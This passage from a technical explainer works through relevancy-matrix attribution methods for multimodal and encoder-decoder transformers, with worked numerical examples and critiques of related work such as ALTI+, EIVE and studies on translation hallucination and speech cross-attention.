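R̄(m, k) = R̂(m, k) / Ŝ(m) + I(m, k). (9)

Each row of R̄ sums to 2, with 1 for the token itself and 1 for everything self-attention has mixed in. If self-attention has added nothing to a row, the formula divides zero by zero, so a program must handle that case separately.

When text tokens draw on image tokens, the updates are

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Āᵗⁱ R̄ⁱⁱ, (10)
Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Āᵗⁱ Rⁱᵗ. (11)

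Eq. 10 includes the factor R̄ⁱⁱ because image positions have already mixed with each other. A word that draws on the bus position also receives whatever that position took from the sky. The paper gives the same reason for the factor (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ, which is R̄ᵗᵗ with its rows and columns swapped, but the effect of this factor is harder to interpret.

Eq. 11 covers text content that reaches text tokens through the image. Suppose the bus position took 0.5 from the word "colour" in an earlier layer, and CLS draws on the bus position with a weight of 0.4. Eq. 11 then adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the "colour" entry in the CLS row of Rᵗᵗ.

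When image tokens attend to text, the letters for text and image again swap places. LXMERT computes the two directions in parallel, so both updates must use the relevancy matrices from before the layer.

CLS is a text token in LXMERT, so the final scores are its row in Rᵗᵗ, with one score per word, and its row in Rᵗⁱ, with one score per image region. The other two matrices do not appear in the map, but they are needed to compute the updates.

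### A worked example

Take a text with the tokens CLS and "colour" and an image with the regions bus and sky. One layer of self-attention in each branch comes first, and then the text draws on the image. After Eq. 5 the matrices are

Āᵗᵗ = rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 0.2),
Āⁱⁱ = rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1),
Āᵗⁱ = rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0).

The first row of Āᵗⁱ is for CLS and has 0.4 for the bus and 0.1 for the sky. The row for "colour" has 0.2 for the bus.

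Self-attention (Eq. 6) adds Āᵗᵗ and Āⁱⁱ to the identity matrices, so

Rᵗᵗ = rows (1.1, 0.3) and (0, 1.2),
Rⁱⁱ = rows (1.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 1.1).

For the normalisation we take the identity away again. The remainders are Āᵗᵗ and Āⁱⁱ, with row sums of 0.4 and 0.2 for the text and 0.2 and 0.4 for the image. After dividing and adding the identity back, we have

R̄ᵗᵗ = rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0, 2),
R̄ⁱⁱ = rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 1.25).

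For co-attention (Eq. 10), we first multiply Āᵗⁱ by R̄ⁱⁱ. The CLS row becomes

0.4 × (1.5, 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.75, 1.25) = (0.675, 0.325),

and the row for "colour" becomes 0.2 × (1.5, 0.5) = (0.3, 0.1). Then we multiply by (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ, which has the rows (1.25, 0) and (0.75, 2):

CLS: 1.25 × (0.675, 0.325) ≈ (0.844, 0.406),
"colour": 0.75 × (0.675, 0.325) + 2 × (0.3, 0.1) ≈ (1.106, 0.444).

If the model ended here, the map would give the bus 0.844 and the sky 0.406. The words would keep their scores from Rᵗᵗ, because Rⁱᵗ is still zero and Eq. 11 adds nothing.

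In LXMERT, a self-attention layer follows each co-attention step. If this layer has the same weights as before, Eq. 7 raises the bus's score to 0.844 + 0.1 × 0.844 + 0.3 × 1.106 ≈ 1.26 and the sky's to about 0.58.

### A single-stream model needs only one rule

VisualBERT has one sequence and only self-attention, so the method needs a single matrix R with a row and a column for every token. R starts as the identity matrix, and Eq. 6 is the only update. With 20 text tokens and 36 image regions, R is 56 × 56, and its CLS row contains the scores for all words and regions.

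We can check what happened to the other rules by dividing the large matrix into blocks. Its upper half, which belongs to the text positions, consists of Rᵗᵗ and Rᵗⁱ. Written out block by block, Eq. 6 says

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Āᵗᵗ Rᵗᵗ + Āᵗⁱ Rⁱᵗ,
Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + Āᵗᵗ Rᵗⁱ + Āᵗⁱ Rⁱⁱ.

The first line contains the terms added in Eq. 6 and Eq. 11. The second contains the term added in Eq. 7 and ends with a form of Eq. 10 that omits the normalisation and the factor (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ. One rule therefore covers all the routes that the two-stream method handles separately.

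Current text-generating models also have one sequence, so researchers who apply the method to them need only Eq. 6, though they often change details. *DEX-AR* uses for comparison a version that computes a new matrix for each word of the answer and adds the heads before removing negative values, so heads with opposite signs can cancel. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes a variant that adds the identity matrix and makes each row sum to one at every layer, to keep long products stable.

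### The transposed factor

Eq. 10 includes (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ but the block calculation does not, even though co-attention is the same operation whether we write it as a separate step or as part of one large attention matrix. The explanation below follows from the equations, and no published experiment has tested it.

In the example, content from the bus region may first move between image positions, which R̄ⁱⁱ records. It then enters the CLS position through co-attention, which Āᵗⁱ records. The earlier self-attention among text tokens is not part of this route because it took place before any image content had reached the text. Strict composition of the steps therefore gives Āᵗⁱ R̄ⁱⁱ. Eq. 7 covers any later exchange between text positions.

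| Amount added to the CLS row | Bus | Sky | Sky's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Āᵗⁱ Rⁱⁱ, as in a single sequence | 0.470 | 0.150 | 24.2% |
| Āᵗⁱ R̄ⁱⁱ, with normalised rows | 0.675 | 0.325 | 32.5% |
| (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Āᵗⁱ R̄ⁱⁱ, as in Eq. 10 | 0.844 | 0.406 | 32.5% |

The row for "colour" shows the effect of the extra factor. The score of 1.106 for "colour" and the bus is the sum of 0.75 × 0.675 and 2 × 0.3. The first term comes from the CLS position, which already contains some of the word "colour" and draws on the bus. The second comes from the position of "colour", which also draws on the bus. Eq. 10 thus finds all the positions that contain some of an original word and adds up what they draw from a region.

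This is a reasonable way to measure how strongly a word and a region interact. The query vector at the CLS position comes partly from "colour", so the attention from CLS to the bus is partly attention from "colour" to the bus.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction for this purpose. Its "modified interaction map" converts the attention between mixed tokens into attention between the original words and image patches, and its update has the same form as Eq. 10, with a transposed text matrix on the left. However, the paper keeps this map separate from the relevance map used to explain an answer, whose cross-attention update has no transposed factor and follows the strict composition.

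Eq. 10, by contrast, adds an interaction score to Rᵗⁱ, but the other rules treat the rows of Rᵗⁱ as positions. In the example, Eq. 7 later treats 1.106 as the amount of bus content at the position of "colour", although only 0.3 arrived there. When CLS draws on that position with a weight of 0.3, the bus gains 0.332 instead of 0.09. Nearly half of the 0.332 comes from counting a route from the bus through CLS to the position of "colour". That route does not exist, because "colour" and then the bus contributed to CLS, but no bus content moved from CLS to the position of "colour".

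The factor can also change the order of the regions. In the example, it only multiplied the CLS row by 1.25, because "colour" had taken nothing from CLS. Suppose instead that the self-attention row of "colour" is (0.2, 0), so it draws only on CLS, and its row in Āᵗⁱ is (0, 1), so it draws only on the sky. CLS itself still receives the same amounts from the image, and strict composition still gives 0.675 for the bus and 0.325 for the sky. But Eq. 10 gives 1.594 for the bus and 1.656 for the sky, which puts the sky first.

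The left factor is probably not a misprint, since it appears in both the preprint and the conference version, and Chefer and colleagues also use it when they adapt rollout to two kinds of input. The paper's ablation removes both self-attention factors from Eq. 10 at once, so it is unknown whether the left factor improves the maps. Anyone who wants the CLS row to show what reached CLS can leave that factor out and compare the maps with and without it.

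Some later adaptations do not use Eq. 10. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) explains models that control robots, in which movement tokens draw on text and image tokens through cross-attention. It lists the 2021 method among those made only for square attention matrices, which overlooks that method's co-attention rules. GRAF-VLA takes a weighted sum of the cross-attention layers and then adds a separate map for self-attention. If a movement token draws on the bus position, which has taken content from the sky, Eq. 10 multiplies the two weights, whereas adding the maps scores each step separately.

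*Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), a study of models that classify images of rock, goes further and simply averages the positive, gradient-weighted CLS rows over the layers for cross-attention. The study describes its versions as adaptations that were not validated as complete reproductions. Results for "the Chefer method" on cross-attention may therefore come from quite different formulas.

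### Why the authors dropped LRP

Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP to avoid writing custom code for every layer. Their method needs only a few hooks, short functions that save the attention weights and gradients while the model runs. They tried using LRP scores in Eq. 5 and found little difference in removal tests, so they advise against the extra work.

The gradient calculation above suggests why so little changed. In Transformer attribution, LRP accounted for the values when scoring an attention weight. The gradient already does this, since it contains the value vector. Both formulas correct the same error in the raw weights, but they are not equivalent, because LRP also divides relevance among inputs at every later layer.

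Without LRP, the method also can't be said to conserve relevance. This matters little in practice, because the final map from Transformer attribution could also only be used to rank tokens.

### What the matrices leave out

The four matrices change only at attention steps. Feed-forward networks and layer normalisation have no update rule, although they influence the gradients that pass back through them. A feed-forward network does not move content between tokens, but it can amplify or erase what a token has collected. If it erases the bus content at the CLS position, the entry in Rᵗⁱ stays the same.

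Similarly, the value vectors enter Ā only through the gradient. The skip connection always counts as 1, whatever the length of the vector it carries, so a position whose old vector is much longer than the attention output gets the same 1 as a position where attention nearly overwrites the old content.

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) raise both points in *Token Transformation Matters*. They say that existing methods, including this one, "merely consider these attention weights", which is too strong for this method because it also uses gradients. They multiply each attention weight by the ratio of the token vector's length after the value and output projections to its length before, and by a measure of how well the projections preserve its direction. They also add a separate update for the feed-forward network.

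Wu and colleagues tested their version on DeiT by measuring how well each map overlapped with the outline of the object. The average overlap rose from 61.6% for the relevancy-matrix method to 64.2%. In a separate test on the vision transformer ViT-B, adding the length and direction factors raised average overlap from 58.3% to 60.3%. Correcting the omission therefore improved these maps by only a few percentage points. Overlap with an outline measures plausibility, so the gain does not by itself show that the maps became more faithful.

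The method also ignores how attention weights arise from queries and keys. It treats the weights as given and follows the content that flows through them. In the question "What colour is the bus?", the word "bus" may make CLS attend to the bus rather than the sky. If the word does this without contributing much content of its own, it gets a low score in Rᵗᵗ, even though replacing it would change which part of the image the model attends to.

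Finally, the method discards negative evidence, as Transformer attribution does.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined how often maps get the direction of an effect wrong. They removed the token with the largest score in each map and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction implied by the score's sign. Removing a token with a positive score should lower confidence. If confidence rose instead, the map had scored evidence against the answer as evidence for it.

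In visual question answering, raw attention failed this test in 40% of cases. Multiplying it by the gradient reduced the failures to 6%. The failure rate was 25% with the size of the gradient alone and 27% with its sign alone, so both size and sign matter. These results support the product in Eq. 5, but not the step that removes negative values, because this comparison allowed negative products.

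Liu and colleagues also tested the complete relevancy-matrix method on LXMERT and VisualBERT. It generally did better than the other methods for transformers, but every method in the study made such errors. In their experiments with simpler attention models, errors became more frequent as they added layers. A positive score in a relevancy matrix is therefore good but imperfect evidence that the token supports the answer.

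### How much the skip connection should count

Huang and colleagues accept most of the method but object to how it handles skip connections. Eq. 6 adds the old matrix and the attention term with the same coefficient, and Eq. 9 gives a token's own content and its context the same total weight. In a trained model, one may matter far more than the other.

Measurements on language models support the objection. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output vector of each attention step into the part that came from the token itself and the part that came from other tokens, then compares their lengths, taking layer normalisation into account. On Wikipedia passages, the share from other tokens averaged 18.8% in the standard BERT model and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a later model of the same design.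 Rollout's formula, which gives the skip connection half the weight, implies about 48%.

The share varied widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3% for single tokens in BERT. It also depended on the model's depth, averaging 37% in a very small BERT and 15% in a large one. These figures measure the lengths of vectors rather than their effect on an answer, and a short vector can still determine a prediction.

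They apply most directly to rollout, which makes the half-and-half assumption at every layer. Eq. 9 makes it once, for everything self-attention has added up to that point. If other tokens supplied 19% of each vector at every layer and the shares multiplied, a token's own content would fall to 0.81⁹ ≈ 15% after LXMERT's nine text layers. An equal split would then overstate the token's own share rather than understate it. The safer objection to Eq. 9 is that it gives every row the same split. A row's context ends up as 1 whether self-attention has added a total of 0.4 or 0.002.

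Eq. 6 has a different problem, because its two terms are not on the same scale. Each row of the identity matrix adds up to 1, but the size of Ā depends on the gradients. Doubling all of a model's output scores would leave its answers unchanged but double every gradient, which could change the ranking of the tokens.

Suppose CLS attends to the bus with weight 0.1 and to the road with weight 0.4, and the road attended to the sky with weight 0.2 in an earlier layer. The bus scores 0.1 and the sky 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Doubling the gradients doubles each weight, so the bus scores 0.2 and the sky 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The larger the gradients, the more the scores favour long routes through many layers over direct ones.

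Huang and colleagues replace the plain sum with a weighted one,

R ← αR + βĀR, with β = 1 − α,

and first make each row of Ā add up to one. Every row of R then also adds up to one, so its entries are shares. To find α, they compare the token vectors Y that enter the attention step with the vectors Y′ that attention produces, before the skip connection adds the two:

α = average of (∇Y ⊙ Y)⁺ / [(∇Y ⊙ Y)⁺ + (∇Y′ ⊙ Y′)⁺].

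The product of a number and its gradient estimates how much that number contributes to the chosen score. If this product is 0.8 for an entry of Y and 0.2 for the matching entry of Y′, the skip connection gets 0.8 for that entry. The layer's α is the average of these values over all entries. Doubling the output scores changes neither α nor the normalised Ā, so this version avoids the scale problem.

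Applying it to the bus and the sky with α = 0.5 in both layers gives a CLS row of 0.5 for the text, 0.3375 for the bus and 0.1625 for the sky. With α = 0.8, these values become 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The sky's share of the image relevance falls from 32.5% to 25% because the bus position keeps more of its own content and takes less from the sky.

One weakness is that α is the same for all tokens in a layer. The wide range that Kobayashi and colleagues measured suggests that tokens in the same layer may need different weights.

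To test the method, Huang and colleagues built a model called CLIPmapper, which feeds the outputs of a frozen CLIP into a small trained network. The network has a single-stream version with eight layers and a two-stream version with three. Both versions answered about 65% of questions correctly on a standard test, compared with 72.4% for LXMERT. Using 10,000 held-out questions, the researchers then removed words or image patches in order of their scores and recorded how accuracy changed.

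On text, the computed weights gave better results than fixing α and β at 0.5. This comparison isolates the effect of the weights, but the fixed version differs from the 2021 method, which does not normalise Ā in Eq. 6. Huang and colleagues report an advantage over the 2021 method when they remove words, but for image patches they claim only to do better than rollout. They present these results as curves without numerical scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. They also acknowledge that the additional gradients make the method slower. The theoretical case for weighting the skip connection is therefore stronger than the experimental evidence so far, particularly for images.

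## Encoder-decoder models: from a detected object or an output word back to the input

An encoder-decoder model needs fewer relevancy matrices than LXMERT, because the decoder draws on the encoder's finished output and nothing flows back.

In the object detector DETR, a convolutional network computes a feature map from the image, and the cells of that map are the encoder's tokens. The decoder's tokens are the object queries. Chefer and colleagues keep three matrices, labelled with e for encoder and d for decoder.

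| Matrix | What an entry measures | Steps that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rᵉᵉ | content from a cell at a cell's position | encoder self-attention (Eq. 6) |
| Rᵈᵈ | content from a query at a query's position | decoder self-attention (Eq. 6) |
| Rᵈᵉ | content from a cell at a query's position | decoder self-attention (Eq. 7) and cross-attention (Eq. 10) |

A fourth matrix, Rᵉᵈ, would record query content at image positions. It would stay at zero because the encoder takes no input from the decoder. Eq. 11 is therefore unnecessary, since here it would only add Āᵈᵉ Rᵉᵈ, which is zero, to Rᵈᵈ.

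### From row j to the j-th object

The rules follow the order of the computation. Eq. 6 builds up Rᵉᵉ over DETR's six encoder layers, after which Rᵉᵉ stays fixed. Each of the six decoder layers begins with self-attention among the queries (Eqs. 6 and 7) and continues with cross-attention to the image (Eq. 10):

Rᵈᵉ ← Rᵈᵉ + (R̄ᵈᵈ)ᵀ Āᵈᵉ R̄ᵉᵉ.

Query j produces the j-th detection, so row j of Rᵈᵉ contains a score for each cell's contribution to that detection. Arranging the row as a grid and enlarging it to the size of the image gives a heatmap.

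The gradients in Eq. 5 must come from the class score of the same query. For a photograph of a cat and a remote control, we run the model once but compute the gradients and the matrices twice, once for each object. DETR predicts the box in a separate output branch, so the heatmap explains the label "cat", not the box's position. The method also traces relevance back only as far as the output of the convolutional network. Each cell of that output corresponds to one square of the image, but its vector depends on pixels well beyond that square.

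Take an image with only two cells, cat and sofa, and let query 1 detect the cat and query 2 the sofa. We want the map for query 1. Suppose that before the last decoder layer the rows of Rᵈᵉ are (0.6, 0.2) for query 1 and (0.1, 0.5) for query 2. In that layer, query 1 first draws on query 2 with a merged weight of 0.2. Eq. 7 adds

0.2 × (0.1, 0.5) = (0.02, 0.10),

so the row of query 1 becomes (0.62, 0.30). A third of the sofa's score has now arrived through the other query. Query 1 then draws on the cells with merged weights of 0.4 and 0.1. If R̄ᵉᵉ has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 1.25), as R̄ⁱⁱ had in the earlier example, we get

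(0.4, 0.1) R̄ᵉᵉ = (0.675, 0.325).

If query 1 has so far received content only from query 2, its diagonal entry in R̄ᵈᵈ is 1, and the final row is (1.295, 0.625).

The transposed factor, which can distort the maps for LXMERT, has little effect in this last step. No self-attention follows, so what query 2 draws from the image can't affect query 1. The gradients for query 2 are therefore zero, and so is its row in Āᵈᵉ. The factor can only multiply the new contribution to row 1 by a number between 1 and 2. In earlier decoder layers, it can still mix in what other queries drew from the image.

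### A simpler rule for cross-attention

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, object to Eq. 10 and to the normalisation in Eqs. 8 and 9. They replace all three with

Rᵈᵉ ← Rᵈᵉ + Āᵈᵉ Rᵉᵉ.

This is the strict composition of steps from the previous section, without the transposed factor or the rescaling of rows. Cui and colleagues argue that the attention map already reflects how the two sources interact, so a method only has to track how much of each source reaches the final features. Their rule also keeps negative gradients, so evidence for and against the object can cancel.

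Cui and colleagues illustrate their results with the same photographs as the 2021 paper. With the original rules, the map for one cat faintly highlights a second cat, and the map for an oven includes a pizza. The simpler rule removes both highlights. They call these highlights noise, but the second cat may have influenced the detection of the first, because DETR's queries exchange information so that the model can take other objects into account. Covering the second cat and checking whether the first cat's score changes would test this.

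One of their variants restores the normalisation of Rᵉᵉ but leaves out the transposed factor. Its maps look the same as those of the original method, and its scores for matching object outlines differ by at most 0.6 points. The factor therefore seems to matter little in DETR, which agrees with the calculation for the last layer.

The normalisation matters more. It gives more weight to the information the encoder has mixed into each cell, which spreads the relevance scores over more of the image. Whether this helps or hurts the outline scores depends on the threshold used to turn a heatmap into an outline.

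### Attention at a few sampled points

Many later detectors have no full cross-attention matrix. At the start of training, each DETR query attends almost evenly to the whole feature map, and the model needs 500 passes through the training data to learn where to attend. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of passes to about a tenth by having each query attend to only a few points.

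In deformable cross-attention, every query has a reference point in the image. For each head, a linear layer maps the query's vector to K offsets from that point and K weights, which a softmax normalizes to sum to one. The head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors at the K resulting points. The layer computes the weights from the query without comparing it to keys, so the features at a point can affect its weight only through information that earlier layers have already added to the query.

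The points usually fall between cells, so the model interpolates between the four nearest ones. Suppose a point has a weight of 0.4 and lies a quarter of the way from one column to the next and halfway between two rows. The two nearer cells each supply 37.5% of its value vector, and the two farther ones 12.5% each. To enter the point in Āᵈᵉ, we can split its weight in the same proportions, which gives 0.15 to each nearer cell and 0.05 to each farther one. All other cells get zero.

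The relevancy rules still apply after this conversion, but two difficulties remain. Both the choice of points and the weights affect the output, but Eq. 5 contains only the gradient with respect to the weights. For example, a query may detect a cat because its offsets lead to the cat's ears, but the formula assigns no relevance to whatever determined those offsets.

The other difficulty is the size of Rᵉᵉ. Zhu and colleagues use four feature maps of different resolutions and also use deformable attention in the encoder. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 1,024 feature-map cells in standard DETR and 21,760 in their model, so Rᵉᵉ grows from about one million entries to 473 million. Each layer's attention matrix is mostly zeros, but the product over six layers becomes dense.

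### EIVE: maps from the detector's own attention

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) uses only the decoder's cross-attention weights, so it needs neither the large matrix nor the gradients. It works with standard and deformable attention. It places each weight at its position in the feature map, enlarges the maps to the size of the image and averages them over the resolutions.

The next step finds the query to explain. For a target object with a given class and box, EIVE scores each query in the last layer by

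φ = (probability of the class) × (overlap of the predicted box with the target box)

and chooses the highest. It then follows that query back through all six decoder layers. Each layer has its own attention map, which EIVE normalises, and its own value of φ, which becomes the layer's weight. A layer in which the query already had roughly the right class and box therefore counts for more.

EIVE combines the layers by taking a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean at every position, multiplying them and taking the square root. This favours positions that the query attended to across the layers. With two equally weighted layers, a position with attention of 0.2 in both has a score of 0.2. A position with 0.4 in one and 0.01 in the other has a slightly higher arithmetic mean, 0.205, but its geometric mean is only 0.063, so its score is 0.114.

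Xiang and colleagues tested EIVE on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. On DETR, EIVE took 0.044 seconds per object, compared with about 0.17 seconds for gradient-based methods and 18 to 63 seconds for methods that mask the image repeatedly. On Deformable DETR, restoring image regions in the order of EIVE's scores brought the class confidence back faster than with any rival method (0.387 against 0.310 for the next best, where higher is better). When regions were removed in that order instead, EIVE did slightly worse than the best rival (0.321 against 0.314, where lower is better).

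The comparison leaves out the relevancy-matrix method, the closest alternative, so it is unclear what EIVE gains or loses by dropping gradients. The calculation suggests some losses. EIVE treats each cell of the encoder's output as if it contained only its own part of the image, although six encoder layers have mixed the cells. It also ignores the value vectors. If we keep the query but ask about "bed" instead of "person", the attention maps stay the same and only the layer weights change.

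Xiang and colleagues also offer an optional training step that builds the explanation into the detector by adding a loss term. The term favours query attention in or near the true box and penalises attention far outside it. With images of 800 pixels, the share of the map's total score that lies inside the box rose from 79% to 94% on Deformable DETR. The loss rewards nearly the same quantity, so this gain is weak evidence of faithfulness. Deformable DETR's average precision also rose, from 38.2 to 39.6 points, while another detector, DAB-DETR, gained only 0.1.

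### How much a translation owes to the source

In machine translation, the decoder's tokens are the words already written (the prefix), so Rᵈᵈ also describes part of the input. To explain the next word, we would read the last written word's row in Rᵈᵉ for the source sentence and its row in Rᵈᵈ for the prefix.

We would learn little from comparing the totals of those rows, though, because the last word's score for itself starts at 1 and everything added later depends on the size of the gradients. To find out whether a word came mainly from the source or the prefix, we need scores that are shares of a fixed total.

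LRP divides a fixed total of relevance between the source and the prefix. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) set the relevance of the most likely next word's score to 1 and pass it down through the decoder. At each cross-attention step, some of the relevance goes to the encoder and through its layers to the source words. If the upper layer of a two-layer decoder sends 0.4 to the encoder and the lower layer sends 0.2, the source has a share of 0.6 and the prefix has the remaining 0.4. The total relevance is therefore not constant across the decoder's layers, but the source and prefix shares still sum to 1.

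They used a version of the positive-only rule. They had tried giving negative contributions equal weight, but the heatmaps did not look reasonable to them. The shares therefore divide only the evidence in favour of a word, and another rule might divide it differently.

The researchers trained English-French models on between 1 and 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. The source share falls as the translation gets longer and drops sharply when the model predicts the end-of-sentence token. This makes sense because the model has to keep a growing sentence fluent, and when it should stop depends on what it has already written.

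**Training data.** In models trained on more data, the source receives a larger share of the relevance at almost every position, and that relevance is concentrated on fewer source words. Voita and colleagues measure the concentration by entropy, which is high when relevance is spread evenly and low when a few words have most of it.

**Training stages.** Early in training, the source share falls and relevance becomes more concentrated. Most of the total change happens in this period. Then the source share rises again and relevance spreads over more words. After about 20,000 batches, the remaining changes are small. With 20 million sentence pairs, training lasts long enough for relevance to slowly become more concentrated again.

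Voita and colleagues also replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated French sentence. Even a single wrong word lowered the source share at all later positions, and the remaining share was spread thinly over the source. This resembles hallucination, in which a model writes a fluent translation that has little to do with the source sentence.

A possible cause is exposure bias. In normal training the model always receives a correct prefix, but in use it continues from its own words, which may be wrong. Minimum Risk Training avoids this mismatch by training the model on translations it has generated. When given unrelated prefixes, a model trained this way had the highest source share and the most concentrated relevance of the models tested. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source share, whereas replacing source words lowered it. These results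 come from changing the training, so they support the explanation better than a correlation would.

### ALTI+: one vector for each input token

LRP computes the two shares by working backward from a score. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) work forward, as in rollout, but replace the attention weights with a measure of each token's contribution. Their method, ALTI+, extends an earlier method for encoders to encoder-decoder models.

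The first task is to write a layer's output as a sum with one vector per input token. Attention and the skip connection already produce such a sum. Layer normalisation divides it by a standard deviation, which is a known number once the model has run, so we can divide each part separately. The output at position i is then

x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + ε,

where Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the part that comes from token j, and ε collects the constant terms. The skip connection belongs to the part with j = i.

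ALTI+ then measures how close each part lies to the whole. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the entries of two vectors, and subtracts it from the size of the output:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖ − ‖x̃ᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖), divided by the sum of these values over all tokens.

Suppose three tokens contribute (5, 1), (1, 1) and (−2, −1). The output is their sum, (4, 1), which has size 5. The contributions are at distances 1, 3 and 8 from the output. Subtracting each distance from 5 and replacing negative results with zero gives 4, 2 and 0, or shares of 67%, 33% and 0%. The third vector is longer than the second, but its share is zero because it points away from the output. Negative evidence is likewise set to zero in the relevancy matrices.

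In a decoder layer, self-attention comes first and gives each prefix word a share of its output. Cross-attention then combines contributions from the source positions with one from the skip connection, which carries the self-attention output. If two source positions have shares of 0.3 and 0.2, the skip connection has the remaining 0.5. ALTI+ divides this 0.5 among the prefix words in proportion to their self-attention shares. If those shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the prefix words get 0.3 and 0.2, and the source and prefix shares together still add up to one.

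To combine layers, Ferrando and colleagues first multiply the encoder's share matrices into one, Cᵉⁿᶜ. The source scores after decoder layer l are

R(l) = C(prefix, l) R(l−1) + C(source, l) Cᵉⁿᶜ.

The first term carries forward the source content that earlier layers put into the prefix positions, as Eq. 7 does. The second adds what this layer takes from the encoder, traced back to the original words, and corresponds to Eq. 10 without the transposed factor. If the first layer takes half of each vector from the source and the second takes 0.4, the source's total share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. For the prefix, the method multiplies the prefix matrices of all layers.

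ALTI+ stops at the last decoder vector and leaves out the feed-forward networks and the step that turns the vector into word probabilities. It therefore produces one map for each output position, regardless of which word is being explained. If the model gives "bank" and "shore" similar probabilities at a position, the map is the same for both, whereas LRP and the gradient methods can explain each word separately.

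Ferrando and colleagues applied the method to a six-layer German-English model and to M2M, a model with 418 million parameters that covers 100 languages. In the encoder, a word contributed on average 41% of the final vector at its own position in the German-English model and 47% in M2M. The rest came from other words.

#### Hallucinated translations

To produce hallucinations, they inserted an "unknown" token into the prefix of the German-English model. They counted a result as a hallucination if the normal translation scored at least 20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the translation with the inserted token scored at most 3. In these cases the source share dropped, and the model largely ignored the source sentence. Voita and colleagues had found the same with unrelated prefixes and a different method, which makes the result more convincing. But both experiments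 disturbed the prefix on purpose, and hallucinations in ordinary use may have other causes.

#### The end-of-sentence token

The decoder often gives the source's end-of-sentence token a large attention weight, but ALTI+ assigns the token almost no contribution. In nearly every layer, this weight correlates strongly with the skip connection's share of the contribution. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model uses the token to bypass the source when the next word depends mainly on the prefix. The token is thus an attention sink, like the separator token in BERT.

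Voita and colleagues found that the end-of-sentence token received more relevance than any other source token, which appears to contradict this result. The studies used different languages, but the discrepancy more likely arises because the methods measure different things. Their version of LRP also passes relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can receive relevance by drawing attention away from other tokens. ALTI+ measures only the content that a token passes on. A token with an influential key and a value that carries almost no content would therefore score high under their LRP and near zero under ALTI+, though neither study tested this explanation.

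#### Low-resource languages

With M2M, the researchers compared translation between English and French or Spanish, which have over 100 million training sentence pairs, with translation between English and Zulu or Xhosa, which have fewer than one million. The source share was much lower for translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than for the other pairs, but there was no such drop from Zulu or Xhosa into English. The researchers suggest that a prefix in a poorly learned language affects the model much as the inserted "unknown" token did, but say this needs further research.

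The finding agrees with that of Voita and colleagues, who saw larger source shares with more training data. But Zulu and Xhosa also build long words from many parts, which the model generates piece by piece. In any language, the later pieces of a word depend heavily on the earlier ones, and this alone could lower the source share.

### Cross-attention over speech

Speech recognition systems use cross-attention for tasks such as finding when a speaker said a word. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested how well cross-attention reflects the input the model used.

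For comparison, they made a map that does not depend on attention using SPES, which blanks out random parts of the spectrogram (the picture of a sound's frequencies over time) and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. Each map took 20,000 trials. They did the same with the encoder's output, setting random vectors to zero, to get a second map that shows what the decoder used. They calculated the Pearson correlation of the cross-attention weights with each map.

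The test covered three models. One has 125 million parameters and transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million parameters, transcribe and translate English and Italian. Individual heads of the smallest model did poorly, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.52, but the average over the heads of its last layer had a correlation of 0.59. The table shows some of the results for the average over all heads and layers.

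| Model and task | Correlation with input map | Correlation with encoder-output map |
|---|---|---|
| 125M, English transcription | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 474M, English transcription | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 474M, Italian to English | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 878M, English to Italian | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 878M, Italian transcription | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Papi and colleagues summarise this by saying that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input relevance and at best 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are correlations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one map that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%, not half. By this measure, cross-attention accounts for about 24% to 40% of the variation in the input map and 27% to 57% of the variation in the encoder-output map.

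The two columns help separate two causes of the mismatch. Cross-attention applies to positions in the encoder's output, which already mix sound from different moments. Comparing cross-attention with the encoder-output map removes the effect of this mixing, and the correlation rises by 0.03 to 0.18. The rise is only a rough estimate of that effect, because the researchers also had to compress the input map in time and frequency before comparing it.

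Even without the mixing, the correlation stays well below 1, and in most of the tests this remaining gap is larger than the effect of mixing. The gap reflects what attention weights leave out, including the size of the value vectors and what later layers do with them, as well as any errors in the comparison maps. The relevancy matrices account for the mixing through Rᵉᵉ and for part of the rest through gradients, but the study tested only plain attention weights, so we can't tell how much the matrices would help with speech.

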